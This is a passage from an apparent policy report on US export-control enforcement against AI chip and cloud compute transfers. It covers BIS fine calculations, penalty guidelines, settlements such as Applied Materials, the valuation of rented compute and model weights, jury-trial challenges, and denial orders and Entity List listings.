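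A diligence defence would excuse an operator that had made specified checks and followed up any warning signs. Section 744.24 already gives suppliers something close to this, because a supplier that collects the required information and finds nothing suspicious will usually lack knowledge. Companies charged with aiding someone else's violation have no such defence, which is odd because they are often further from the customer. For example, a landlord can be strictly liable for helping an operator that is itself liable only if it had knowledge.

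There are good objections to a defence based on specified checks. It could reward operators for collecting documents that nobody reads, and determined customers would learn which documents to forge. BIS can already reduce a careful company's penalty or bring no case. FedEx was also not faultless, since BIS said it knew or should have known about the defect in its software.

A defence still seems better than relying on BIS's discretion, provided that it excludes operators that ignored warning signs. A company deciding whether to build a data centre needs to know which checks will protect it. Resellers would need separate rules, because an operator could otherwise satisfy the checks by naming the reseller as its customer. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal on customer identification, summarised in JD Supra's *BIS Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* (2024),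 would have made American providers responsible for their foreign resellers' checks. A similar condition here would give the Malaysian operator a strong reason to refuse any reseller that would not name its customers.

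## How large can a fine be, and how is it set?

For each violation of the EAR, BIS can impose a fine of up to $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The fixed sum dates from 15 January 2025, and BIS's *Penalties* still listed it in August 2026. Congress originally set it at $300,000 in ECRA in 2018, and the government raises it for inflation.

The two limits are equal when the transaction is worth $187,237. Below that value, the fixed sum is higher, so a company that makes an unlicensed $20,000 sale risks a fine of almost 19 times the price. Above it, the limit is twice the transaction's value, so a $10 million sale can bring a $20 million fine.

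The law on arms exports has a higher fixed limit. David Peters, the head of enforcement at BIS, put it at about $1.2 million per unlawful transaction in his testimony to Congress, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* (2026). He argued that ECRA's fines are "not enough to punish and deter bad actors". His comparison matters mainly for small deals, because ECRA also allows a fine of twice the transaction's value, which exceeds $1.2 million once the transaction is worth more than $600,000. Any large order of AI chips is worth far more than that, but a file of model weights may have no price to double.

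### The penalty guidelines

The maximum fine is a poor guide to what a company is likely to pay. In settlements, BIS follows the penalty guidelines in Supplement No. 1 to Part 766 of the EAR, which it revised in September 2024 through *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024). Officials first work out a base amount, which depends on whether the case is "egregious", meaning a particularly serious violation, and whether the company reported itself.

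| Type of case | Base amount | On a $10 million sale | On a $20,000 sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not egregious, self-disclosed | Up to half the transaction value | $5 million | $10,000 |
| Not egregious, not self-disclosed | Up to the transaction value | $10 million | $20,000 |
| Egregious, self-disclosed | Up to half the statutory maximum | $10 million | $187,237 |
| Egregious, not self-disclosed | Up to the statutory maximum | $20 million | $374,474 |

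A finding that a violation was egregious doubles the base amount for the large sale but multiplies it by almost 19 for the small one. The director of BIS's Office of Export Enforcement makes that finding, and since 2024 has not needed the Assistant Secretary's agreement. The director looks mainly at whether the company acted wilfully or recklessly, how much its managers knew, and how much the violation harmed the purpose of the controls. A drafting error leaves it unclear whether the next most important factor is the company's individual characteristics or its failure to disclose.

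BIS then moves the figure up or down, though never above the statutory maximum. Suppose the cloud operator in the example chain has let the tenant use 800 H100s without a licence. BIS would treat the case more severely if the sales director had known about the Chinese parent, or if someone had altered the customer records to hide it. It would be more lenient if the operator had closed the account at once, handed over its records from abroad and improved its checks. The operator could also argue that BIS would probably have granted a licence, because BIS decides applications under section 744.24 case by case. That argument would seldom help a company that had supplied a customer on the Entity List.

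Before September 2024 the guidelines capped the base amount in non-egregious cases at $125,000 for companies that disclosed the violation and $250,000 for those that did not. For a company that disclosed a non-egregious violation worth $100 million, the change raised the maximum base amount from $125,000 to $50 million. BIS also dropped the fixed percentages for some mitigating factors, such as a reduction of up to 25% for a first offence, because companies had begun to assume they were entitled to the reductions.

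Under the revised guidelines, a company's lawyers can calculate the maximum fine much more easily than the likely one, because every base amount is now an "up to" figure with no set discounts. The link between fines and transaction values is more predictable, as BIS claims of the guidelines as a whole.

Many violations never lead to a fine. BIS can instead take no action, send a warning letter, or require training and better procedures. In fiscal year 2025, it issued 455 warning letters and completed 53 administrative enforcement actions, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*.

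### What self-disclosure involves

Disclosing a violation to BIS halves the base amount of the fine. For a significant violation, the company first notifies BIS and then normally has 180 days to send a full account. BIS recommends that the company review its transactions from the previous five years. Since 2024, BIS has also counted a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation against the company, so staying silent can increase the fine as well as forfeit the discount.

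A data centre operator that discloses a violation may commit another by continuing to run the chips, because it knows about the first. It can ask BIS for permission to keep using them. Since 2024 other companies have also been able to notify BIS and ask for permission, which could help a landlord or lender that discovers the violation before the operator admits it. BIS's permission would cover future use but would not excuse the original violation.

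### Applied Materials

The best example of how a fine is calculated is the case of Applied Materials, a Californian company that makes equipment for chip factories. It sold ion implanters, machines that embed charged atoms in silicon, to China's Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC). In September 2020 BIS told Applied by letter that it needed a licence to send SMIC such equipment, and in December BIS put SMIC on the Entity List.

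Applied had been building the equipment in Massachusetts and shipping it straight to China. It now sent partly built machines, and the parts to finish them, to its South Korean subsidiary, which completed and tested them before shipping them to SMIC. Its compliance staff believed this work made the machines Korean under a "substantial transformation" test, which comes from customs law and is not in the EAR. BIS held that the equipment was still American because production had begun in the United States and nearly all the parts came from there.

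BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) sets out 56 violations, one for each machine:

| | Machines | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Shipped to SMIC | 54 | $118,450,150 |
| Attempted shipments | 2 | $7,800,000 |
| Total | 56 | $126,250,150 |
| Fine at twice the value | | $252,500,300 |

The two attempted shipments account for $15.6 million of the fine. If the fixed sum had been the only limit, BIS could have imposed at most about $21 million for all 56 violations.

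BIS probably treated the case as egregious, since the base amount would otherwise have been capped at $126 million. Applied had received a letter about SMIC, and the day after it arrived, a managing director told staff to go into "hyper drive" on the Korean plan. Employees later overrode an automatic block on SMIC shipments whenever a machine passed the company's own checklist. This conduct may explain why the penalty was severe even though BIS described the company's mistake as a "misunderstanding" of the rules.

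Export lawyer Fisher-Owens told Kharon (2026) that the $252.5 million penalty against Applied Materials reflected a lack of "real mitigation" and a view that large companies ignore small fines. According to Mondaq's analysis of the case, maximum fines are uncommon and most settlements are lower, often much lower. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026) reports that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their investigations without action. Applied also had to carry out two audits and faces a suspended denial order for three years.

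A cloud operator that relies on its own lawyers' view that a change of customer is not a transfer may be in a similar position to Applied. Its legal argument would be better than Applied's, but if it lost, its good faith might not protect it from a very large fine.

BIS's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026) calls the fine the agency's second highest. The highest, according to Manufacturing Dive, is the $300 million that the hard drive maker Seagate agreed to pay in 2023. Seagate still appears to hold the record, since a July list of major penalties in Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* (2026) has nothing larger. The record is for a "stand-alone" penalty, the term Peters used. It therefore excludes the $1 billion that the Chinese telecoms company ZTE agreed to pay BIS in 2018, because that settlement grew out of a joint case with other US authorities.

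Seagate's fine was also much smaller than Applied's relative to the value of the goods sold. Seagate had sold Huawei about $1.1 billion of drives and paid a little over a quarter of that, whereas Applied paid twice the value of the goods it shipped.

### How other settlements compare

| Company | Value of the goods | Fine | Fine as a multiple of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | $126.3 million | $252.5 million | 2.0 |
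| Bosch | $72.4 million | $36.2 million | 0.5 |
| Exyte | $2.85 million | $1.5 million | 0.5 |
| Container Manufacturing | $265,000 | $1 million | 3.8 |
| Coastal PVA Technology | $400,088 | $1.7 million (suspended) | 4.2 |

The trade lawyer Jennifer Diaz reports Bosch's fine, which is almost exactly half the value of its sales to Huawei. Half the value is the highest base amount for a self-disclosed case that is not egregious, and Bosch had disclosed its violations. Exyte, which had also disclosed its violations, paid less than a third of its statutory maximum, which Mondaq's *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* (2026) puts at over $5 million.

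The two small American companies received much higher fines in proportion to their sales. Container Manufacturing sold machine parts to Russia, and Mondaq's *BIS Settlement Highlights Russia Export Control Risks For EAR99 Items* suggests that it paid nearly four times the parts' value because it knew two of the shipments were unlawful when it made them. Coastal sold brushes used in chip-making to SMIC companies. According to KPMG (2026), Coastal had no formal compliance programme and said it did not know it needed a licence.

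The sales in Coastal's 18 violations averaged about $22,000 each, so the fixed sum set the maximum fine, which came to $6.7 million in total. Small sales can therefore produce fines many times their value. In practice BIS often eases the penalty. Coastal, for example, will pay nothing if it commits no further violations during a one-year probation.

All of these cases involved invoiced goods. A cloud operator invoices for computing time, and a developer may send weights without an invoice.

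### Rented compute: the rent or the chips?

Under the guidelines, BIS takes the transaction value from commercial documents such as invoices. If the value is "not otherwise ascertainable", BIS may use the market value of the items, the economic benefit to the company, or both. When a company leases out U.S.-origin items, BIS will usually use the value of the lease.

The choice can change the maximum fine by tens of millions of dollars. Tencent's $1.2 billion deal in Japan for 15,000 B200s works out at $80,000 per chip. Assuming the contract runs for three years, the rent is about $26,700 per chip a year, or roughly $3 an hour. The table applies this rent and an assumed purchase price of $40,000 per chip to a rental of 1,000 B200s, three times as many as a data centre can offer restricted-country companies without a licence.

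| Length of rental | Total rent | Maximum fine based on rent | Maximum fine based on the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | $2.2 million | $4.4 million | $80 million |
| One year | $26.7 million | $53.3 million | $80 million |
| 18 months | $40 million | $80 million | $80 million |
| Three years | $80 million | $160 million | $80 million |

For a one-year rental, the lowest of the four base amounts would be up to $13.3 million if based on the rent and up to $20 million if based on the chips' value. The gap is widest for short rentals. A tenant might need the chips for only a month to train a model that it then keeps, but the operator's maximum fine based on rent would be $4.4 million.

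BIS could justify using the chips' value by pointing to its own legal theory, which treats the change of customer as an in-country transfer of the chips. The obvious value of such a transfer is what the chips are worth. The clause on leases may not apply, because the tenant never takes possession of the servers. The clause also covers only "U.S.-origin items", and factories in Taiwan make most advanced AI chips.

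Rent still seems the better measure. The operator keeps the chips and can rent them to someone else the next day, so its contract is much closer to a lease than a sale. The rent also appears on an invoice, which leaves BIS little reason to look for another value. The nearest precedent, the Nordic Maritime case, supports this measure because the judge based the recommended fine on the survey contract, not on the seismic equipment. However, the final decision sent that fine back, so the case is weak authority.

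A supplier's fine raises fewer doubts because the supplier has sold hardware at a stated price, but the fine could be much larger. Suppose the server maker ships 10,000 B200s, worth $400 million at the assumed price, to a data centre that it knows will rent 1,000 of them to the tenant. Section 744.24 requires a licence for chips going to such a data centre, apparently including those meant for other customers. The server maker's maximum fine would then be $800 million, 15 times the maximum for the operator that rents the tenant its chips for a year.

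BIS can also fine several companies over the same rental. For the reseller, the transaction value would presumably be what the tenant pays, which is more than the operator receives if the reseller makes a profit.

### One violation or a thousand?

How BIS counts violations does not affect the maximum while each one is worth more than $187,237, because twice the parts equals twice the whole. If BIS divides a rental into smaller pieces than that, the fixed sum applies to each piece and the total rises. For the one-year rental of 1,000 B200s, valued by its rent, the results would be:

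| What BIS counts as one violation | Number of violations | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| The whole contract | 1 | $53.3 million |
| Each monthly bill | 12 | $53.3 million |
| Each day of use | 365 | $136.7 million |
| Each chip | 1,000 | $374.5 million |

BIS has counted violations in different ways. It charged Applied Materials with one violation per machine, but alleged only 13 violations against Exyte for more than 800 items. SMIC had bought each of Applied's machines as a complete item, which made the machine a natural unit. In a rental, the tenant usually buys computing capacity, not time on particular chips, so the contract or the monthly bill seems a more natural unit.

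The guidelines support the lower figures, because BIS generally charges only the most serious violation in each transaction if a case settles before it reaches a judge. But BIS reserves the right to bring every available charge if the company refuses to settle, so an operator could still face the higher figures.

### Weights sent free of charge

An American developer might send a model's weights, free of charge and without the required licence, to a company on the Entity List. If the transaction value is zero, twice that value is also zero, so the maximum fine is the fixed $374,474 per violation. This is very little compared with the cost of producing the weights, which may have been hundreds of millions of dollars.

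Under the guidelines the fine could be smaller still. In a case that is not egregious, the base amount depends on the transaction value, so here it would be zero. BIS could increase it for aggravating factors, but a developer that had made an honest mistake might well receive only a warning letter. If BIS found the case egregious, the base amount would be up to $374,474, or up to half that if the developer had disclosed the violation itself.

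BIS could instead argue that a free transfer has no ascertainable value and use the market value of the weights. If the developer would normally charge $50 million for a private copy, the maximum would become $100 million. But many developers never sell private copies, so there may be no market price. The guidelines do not include training cost as a measure, but they do include the developer's economic benefit, which would matter if the developer had received something in return, such as valuable data or a share of the recipient's revenue.

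If the value stays at zero, the fine depends on how many violations BIS can count. Sending one file once is probably one violation. A developer that then sent an improved version every month for a year would have made 13 transfers, with a maximum fine of about $4.9 million. Large models usually come as many separate files. If BIS counted 100 files as 100 violations, the maximum fine for a single copy would be $37.4 million, but this would depart from its practice of charging once per transaction.

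A settlement can fall far below such totals. For Lambda Research's 66 alleged violations, the fixed sum alone would have allowed a fine of $24.7 million. Legal 500 reports that Lambda, which had disclosed its own violations, settled for a suspended fine of $2 million.

No case has decided how to value rented compute or model weights, or how to count violations involving them. The guidelines cannot resolve these questions either, because they govern settlements and do not limit what BIS may seek from a judge. ECRA refers only to "the value of the transaction", and since *Loper Bright*, a federal court would not have to accept BIS's reading of that phrase.

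### The choice between settling and fighting

BIS often opens negotiations with a proposed charging letter, a draft of the accusations it will file if the two sides cannot agree. An internal review board advises the Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement on the agency's position at important stages. The company can dispute the facts, offer defences and argue about the factors in the guidelines. If the two sides agree, the Assistant Secretary signs an order that makes the settlement final.

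The company has good reasons to settle at this point. BIS warns that the filed charging letter may contain more violations than the proposed one, and that settling after litigation begins will usually cost more. Applied Materials settled at the proposed-letter stage and admitted the conduct, but it still paid the maximum. Its main benefits may have been fewer charges and the suspension of its denial order.

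BIS also considers whether a company can afford the fine. It can suspend or postpone payment if the threat of paying later should be enough to make the company comply. This could matter for a small reseller with little money, but less so for a large cloud company.

If a case does not settle, it goes to an administrative law judge and then to the Under Secretary. A federal court can send a fine back to the agency if it has not explained the amount properly, as the ruling in *Iran Air* showed, but few companies' cases reach court.

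### Could a company demand a jury?

BIS's judges decide cases without a jury, and a Supreme Court decision has made this easier to challenge. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Court held 6–3 that the SEC could not use its own judges to fine people for securities fraud. The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution preserves the right to a jury in the kinds of civil cases that common-law courts traditionally heard. The Court reasoned that a fine meant to punish or deter was a remedy those courts traditionally imposed, and that securities fraud closely resembled ordinary fraud.

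BIS's fines are also meant to punish and deter, which would help a company argue for a jury trial. The company would have more trouble with the exception for "public rights", matters that Congress may assign to an agency without a jury. The Court traced part of this exception to *Oceanic Steam Navigation v. Stranahan*, a 1909 decision that let customs officials penalise shipping companies for bringing in passengers with contagious diseases. That decision rested on Congress's power over foreign commerce, which also supports export controls. The lack of a close common-law equivalent to exporting without a licence would also weaken the company's case.

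The basic charge would therefore probably survive. A charge of making false statements to BIS is more vulnerable because it looks more like ordinary fraud.

Later decisions suggest that the exception has limits. In *Sun Valley Orchards v. Department of Labor* (2025), a federal appeals court ruled that a farm accused of breaking the terms of a guest-worker programme was entitled to have its case heard in a federal court. The government had argued that the case fell within the exception because it concerned immigration. A company fighting BIS could argue that a penalty case does not fall within the exception just because it relates to foreign trade. BIS could reply that an export licence controls foreign trade directly, whereas the farm's dispute was about how it treated its workers.

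Appeals courts also disagreed in 2025 about fines imposed by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms. One overturned a $57 million fine against AT&T, while two others upheld similar fines against its competitors. The Supreme Court agreed in January 2026 to hear the dispute. One argument in the dispute was that a company could refuse to pay and get a jury trial when the government sued to collect. Refusing to pay BIS is riskier than refusing to pay the FCC, because BIS can make a company's export licences depend on payment, as it did with Applied Materials.

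If courts extended *Jarkesy* to export controls, BIS could still settle cases, since a company can give up its right to a jury. Contested fines would have to go through federal court, which would be slower and give companies more bargaining power. The ruling would have less effect on licence revocations and denial orders, which are not fines. It is uncertain whether a Malaysian operator with no presence in the United States could claim the right to a jury.

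### The ECRA Penalty Increase Act

The ECRA Penalty Increase Act, a bill before Congress, would greatly raise the maximum fine for each violation, to $1.2 million or four times the transaction's value, whichever is greater (U.S. House of Representatives, *H.R. 5853*, 2025). Keith Self, a Texas Republican, introduced it in October 2025 and said that companies breaking the law should pay "a price that actually hurts" (Office of Congressman Keith Self, *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement*, 2025).

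The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2026) approved the bill by 44 votes to 0 on 22 April 2026, though it could still be amended before any final vote. Senators John Kennedy, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, sponsor a Senate version with the same figures, *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018*. That version went to the Senate Banking Committee on 24 June, according to wtfvote.us's tracking page, *A bill to amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018* (2026). In September, CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) still described legislation to raise the fines as pending. Like the Remote Access Security Act, the bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

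The higher limits would apply only to violations committed after the bill became law. The table shows what the limits would be in the cases above, using the rent as the value of the one-year rental.

| Case | Present maximum | Maximum under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct like Applied Materials' | $252.5 million | $505 million |
| 1,000 B200s rented for a year | $53.3 million | $106.7 million |
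| Free weights, sent once | $374,474 | $1.2 million |
| Free weights with 12 monthly updates | $4.9 million | $15.6 million |

The bill would more than triple the limit for free weights, to $1.2 million, but that is still a small sum for a large AI developer. Congress could fix this more directly by telling BIS how to value an item that has no price, for example by its development cost.

The bill would also leave the base amounts in settlements of non-egregious cases unchanged unless BIS revised its guidelines, because under the present guidelines only the base amounts for egregious cases depend on the statutory maximum. An operator that rented out the 1,000 B200s through an honest mistake and did not report it would face a base amount of up to $26.7 million both before and after the change.

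## What do licence revocation, denial orders and debarment do?

BIS can also deny a company things it needs to do business, such as chips, spare parts or the right to export. The State Department can bar a company from exporting arms, and any federal agency can exclude it from government contracts.

| Measure | Legal basis | Who decides | Trigger | Usual length | How to challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
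| Licence suspension or revocation | EAR, § 750.8 | BIS | No violation needed | Until BIS restores the licence or it expires | Appeal to the Under Secretary |
| Temporary denial order | EAR, § 766.24 | Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement | An imminent violation | Up to 180 days, renewable | Appeal to an administrative law judge, then the Under Secretary |
| Denial order after a BIS case | EAR, § 764.3 | Under Secretary, or Assistant Secretary in a settlement | A violation | Varies (15 years for Nordic Maritime) | Federal court, but no appeal from a settlement |
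| Denial order after a conviction | EAR, § 766.25 | Director of the Office of Export Enforcement | Conviction for certain crimes | Up to 10 years from the conviction | Appeal to the Under Secretary |
| Entity List designation | EAR, § 744.11 | A committee of several departments | Activity contrary to US security or foreign policy | Indefinite | Request for removal |
| Arms-export debarment | Arms-export regulations, § 127.7 | State Department | A conviction or a serious violation | Three years | Hearing and appeal if administrative; otherwise a request for reinstatement |
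| Suspension from government contracts | Federal Acquisition Regulation, subpart 9.4 | An agency's debarring official | Evidence of serious misconduct | Up to 12 months, longer once legal proceedings begin | Written reply, then federal court |
| Debarment from government contracts | Federal Acquisition Regulation, subpart 9.4 | An agency's debarring official | A conviction or other proof of serious misconduct | Up to three years | Written reply, then federal court |

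### Losing a licence

BIS can suspend or revoke any licence, in whole or in part, "without notice" under *Part 750*. The company need not have done anything wrong. BIS (2011) explained that it could also revoke a licence because the United States now had an interest, including a foreign-policy interest, in stopping the trade. The agency can also halt a shipment already on its way and order its return.

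eCFR's *§ 764.6 Protective administrative measures* accordingly lists revocation as a protective measure, which the EAR treat as distinct from a sanction. Oddly, this gives a company that is applying for a licence more protection than one that already has it. BIS must give an applicant its reasons before refusing and allow 20 days for a reply, whereas a licence holder can lose its licence overnight and appeal only afterwards.

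A licence is also void from the day BIS issued it if someone made a false statement or hid a material fact in the application. Suppose the server maker in the example chain gets a licence to supply the cloud operator, and supports its application with a letter from the reseller that falsely denies having Chinese-owned customers. Every shipment under that licence would be unlicensed, even though the server maker believed the letter.

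Licences usually last four years, and a licence for hardware covers a fixed quantity and value. If BIS revoked the server maker's licence halfway through, the operator would keep the servers already delivered but not receive the rest.

The effect would be less clear if BIS revoked a licence that allowed the operator to rent the tenant 800 H100s. BIS regards the chips as transferred when the restricted use begins, so the licensed transfer would already have happened, and the operator could argue that it needed no further permission. BIS would probably reply that the service needs a licence for as long as it lasts. Jones Day describes the 90-day requirement in that way, as a licence to "continue such services". BIS could avoid the argument by adding a condition to each licence that the service must stop when the licence ends.

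### Shipments after a suspension: Solventum

Solventum, a medical products company in Minnesota, had permission to supply SMIC South, a Chinese chipmaker on the Entity List, until BIS partially suspended that permission. Global Sanctions' *US reaches settlement agreement with Solventum over unlawful liqui-cel exports* (2026) reports that Solventum then aided the sale and transfer of 87 filtration devices to SMIC South between December 2023 and January 2024 without the required licence. The devices were EAR99, so they needed a licence only because SMIC South was on the Entity List. Solventum paid $1.6 million to settle two charges of aiding or abetting a violation. MLex's *US Commerce settles with Solventum over Entity List sale allegations* (2026) also reports the settlement, based on BIS's official statement of 8 April.

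The fine was large relative to the sales. Hoodline's *Feds Nail Maplewood's Solventum With $1.6 Million Fine Over China Sales* (2026), citing the Star Tribune, puts the sales at roughly $1 million, starting in 2021. If the two charges cover all of them, the maximum fine was about $2 million. The business still belonged to 3M when the devices were sold, because 3M did not spin off Solventum until April 2024.

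A partial suspension may be easier to miss than a full one, because the licence still covers some orders. A supplier that sends a data centre spare parts every week would risk missing it, especially if its system reorders them automatically.

### Losing trusted-buyer status

A validated end-user is a foreign company that BIS trusts to receive certain items without individual licences. In October 2024 BIS created a version of the programme for data centres, which would have let approved operators receive advanced chips under one general authorisation (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). A few months later, the AI Diffusion Rule split this version in two. Companies from the United States and its close partners could get approval to build almost anywhere if they kept at least 75% of their controlled chips in those countries (Mondaq, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion"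 Rulemaking*, 2025). Other companies could get approval only for specified places and up to a specified scale.

Holland & Knight reports that the November 2026 rule abolished the data-centre programme, so BIS can no longer punish an operator by expelling it. In the United Arab Emirates, however, the rule requires a licence for advanced chips unless BIS has already approved all the parties to the transaction. An operator there that lost its approval would be in much the same position as an expelled validated end-user.

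The older programme for other industries still exists. BIS removed three chip plants in China from it effective at the end of 2025, according to Miller & Chevalier. Removal does not itself cut off a plant's supplies, but its suppliers must apply for licences they did not need before. BIS has 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, not counting the time it spends on some checks. That is a long wait for a factory with a broken machine, and a data centre would face the same delay.

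### Temporary denial orders

BIS can ban a company from trade in items under the EAR before proving a violation or even bringing a charge. The Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement does this by issuing a temporary denial order without hearing the company first. BIS must show that the order is needed to prevent an imminent violation, but under eCFR's *§ 766.24 Temporary denials*, a violation can be imminent because it is likely, even if its timing is unknown. Past conduct can be enough to show this if it was, for example, deliberate or covert rather than merely technical or negligent.

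An operator that rented out too many chips by mistake and closed the account when it found out would therefore be a poor candidate for such an order, but a much better one if it had instead moved the tenant behind a second reseller after BIS started asking questions.

A temporary denial order lasts up to 180 days. BIS can renew it repeatedly, for up to a year at a time if the apparent violations form a pattern. The company can appeal at any point, but only on the ground that the evidence does not support the finding of an imminent violation. The judge has 10 working days to recommend a decision, and the Under Secretary has five more to make it. The order stays in force during the appeal. BIS also publishes it, so the company's lenders and customers will know about it.

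This speed matters for rented computing power because training a model can take only weeks, and a fine two years later would come too late to stop it. A temporary order could come in time, but it works mainly through the operator's suppliers, and the servers would keep running unless the operator obeyed.

### Full denial orders and why they bind everyone else

A longer denial order can follow either a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) case or a criminal conviction. According to BIS, qualifying crimes include export violations, smuggling, conspiracy, false statements and some espionage offences. After a conviction, BIS normally lets the company comment in writing but does not have to prove the offence again. Cadence's guilty plea in 2025 exposed it to this kind of order.

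BIS publishes the usual wording of a denial order in Supplement No. 1 to Part 764. The denied company may not take part "in any way" in transactions involving items subject to the EAR that come from the United States. For example, it may not buy, receive, store or finance these items, or benefit from someone else's deal involving them.

The order also binds everyone else, in any country. Nobody may send the denied company an item that is subject to the EAR, help it obtain one, or acquire from it an item exported from the United States. People also may not install, maintain, repair, modify or test such exported items while the denied company has them. A supplier that breaches the order commits its own violation.

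BIS needs denial orders to bind third parties because it cannot physically stop a Malaysian operator from accepting a server. A ban on the operator alone would work only if a company that BIS already distrusts obeyed it. The server maker, the freight company and the bank have other business to lose, so they are more likely to comply.

The ban on repairs covers only items exported from the United States, and some chips made in Taiwan may never enter the country. An engineer might therefore lawfully repair a Taiwanese server for a denied operator if the work used no parts or software exported from the United States. Delivering a new chip would still be a breach, because the ban on supply covers every item subject to the EAR.

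BIS can extend a denial order to related companies and people if this is necessary to prevent evasion. They can be related through ownership, control, a senior position or some other business connection, including one that arises after BIS makes the order. If the tenant's owners registered a new Singapore company, BIS could add it to the order after discovering it. The new company could dispute only whether it was related to the tenant and whether adding it was necessary to prevent evasion.

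### Suspended denial orders as probation

BIS can impose a denial order but suspend it, so the company can keep trading under the threat of a ban if it breaks the rules again. BIS's settlement with Unicat, a Texas company that makes industrial catalysts, suspends a three-year denial order. If Unicat commits another violation within three years, BIS can activate the order and revoke the company's licences at the same time.

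Activating a suspended denial order is much simpler than bringing a new case. BIS applies to the official who signed the order, and that official decides how much opportunity the company gets to respond. The threat of activation is serious for a company that depends on licences, such as Applied Materials, which is under a three-year suspended order and has applied for more than 1,100 licences, according to BIS.

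BIS can also make future licences conditional on compliance with a settlement. Mondaq's *BIS Settles With Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturer* reports that Coastal, the maker of chip-factory brushes, will get future licences only if it completes the training and audit in its settlement. For a violation too serious for a warning letter but not serious enough for a fine, BIS's guidelines allow a suspended denial order with conditions.

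### Putting a foreign provider on the Entity List

A committee of officials from several departments can list a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one. The company gets no hearing before it is listed, and BIS does not have to show that the company broke any rule. A listed company can ask to be removed, but it is unlikely to get help from the courts, as *Changji Esquel* showed.

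A listing is usually milder than a denial order from day to day. Suppliers need a licence to provide the listed company with the items its entry specifies, but the company can keep using the chips it has, and others can generally buy its services. But the listing has no end date, and a cloud operator that cannot get new chips will fall behind its competitors.

BIS made 143 additions to the list in March, September and October 2025 but none in the first half of 2026, according to Miller & Chevalier. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that in November 2026 BIS went beyond its May 2025 warning to companies that train models for restricted-country customers, and said it might list companies in countries that tolerate evasion. It also reports, citing TechCrunch, that the US government has wanted to put Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, on a special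 entity list.

### Arms exports and government contracts

Arms-export debarment bars a company from trade in military goods, services and technical data. Commercial AI chips do not fall under those rules, so debarment matters mainly to a cloud company that has a defence business or stores weapons designs for its customers. Statutory debarment follows a conviction for breaking the arms-export law. The State Department can also impose administrative debarment without a conviction, but it has to prove a serious violation in its own proceedings. In both cases the company has to apply to get its rights back.

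A BIS denial order can have a similar effect without any debarment because, as BIS explains, the State Department may not issue arms-export licences to a company that BIS has banned. The department may also refuse a licence if any party to the export has a conviction for certain crimes. According to FindLaw's *Denial, revocation, suspension, or amendment of licenses and other approvals*, those parties include the applicant's directors and senior officers, its freight forwarders and the end users. A large cloud company could therefore lose its arms-export licences because of one director's conviction.

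Separately, the Defense Department and other agencies can exclude a company from government contracts over export violations, either by suspending it while an investigation continues or by debarring it after a conviction or other proof. An exclusion by one agency generally applies across the federal government, although existing contracts can usually continue. Exclusion costs the Malaysian operator nothing if it has no American government customers, but it could be the most expensive measure for a large American cloud provider or model developer.

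### A cloud provider and a model developer under the same order

Suppose BIS imposes a denial order on a cloud operator that has 10,000 AI chips and plans to add 500 a month. Suppose also that 1% of its chips fail each month and that it needs imported parts to replace them. The table compares the number of chips still working under the order with the number the operator had planned to have.

| Length of ban | Working chips under the ban | Planned chips | Share of plan |
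|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 9,415 | 13,000 | 72% |
| One year | 8,864 | 16,000 | 55% |
| Three years | 6,964 | 28,000 | 25% |

After a year the operator is 7,136 chips short: 6,000 that it never received and 1,136 that have failed. A ban on hardware alone would therefore hurt a growing operator far more than one that was staying the same size.

Software problems would start sooner. BIS counted each automatic update as a separate export in the Lambda Research case, so suppliers would have to immediately stop sending the operator their proprietary drivers and security fixes. The operator could still download software published without restrictions, which the EAR do not cover. But banks and hospitals would be reluctant to leave their data on servers with known security flaws, and some might switch providers within weeks.

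The standard terms also include "using" among the things a denied company may not do in connection with American exports. Read literally, this could require the operator to switch off chips that came from the United States, which would reduce the first column of the table to nearly zero on the first day. The operator could ask BIS for permission to keep them running, and its suppliers could ask for permission to continue essential repairs.

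Suppose BIS imposes the same order on an American developer that imports nothing, trains its models on rented chips in Virginia and sells access through an API. The standard terms apply to exports, so an American cloud company could keep renting it computing power in the United States. On the traditional view, selling API access to foreign customers is not exporting either, so the developer could probably continue to do so.

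A developer under a denial order would lose the right to send its weights abroad, including weights it could normally export without a licence, because the order covers everything subject to the EAR. If it served Asian customers from a data centre in Malaysia, it could not send an improved model there. Under the deemed-export rule, it might also have to keep unpublished technology from some of its foreign employees. For a developer with many foreign researchers, that could do more damage than the loss of foreign sales.

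If the developer's offence was sending weights to a listed company, the denial order would not recover them. A Chinese developer that already trained on Chinese chips would lose less from the order. The harm a denial order does depends on how much the company needs American items, which may have little to do with how serious its violation was.

### Would BIS ban a very large provider?

A full ban on a cloud company that hosts thousands of businesses would harm customers who had done nothing wrong, possibly including US government departments. A provider that knows this may conclude that BIS will never impose such a ban, in which case the threat of one will not deter it.

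BIS has shown some reluctance to interrupt data centres. In May 2026, its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reminded exporters of the existing licence requirement for advanced chips going to companies with a Chinese parent. But Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reports that, until further notice, the guidance did not require genuine data centre operators to stop using or servicing their chips. That was a sensible way to avoid disruption, but it also gave operators reason to think that chips already in place were fairly safe.

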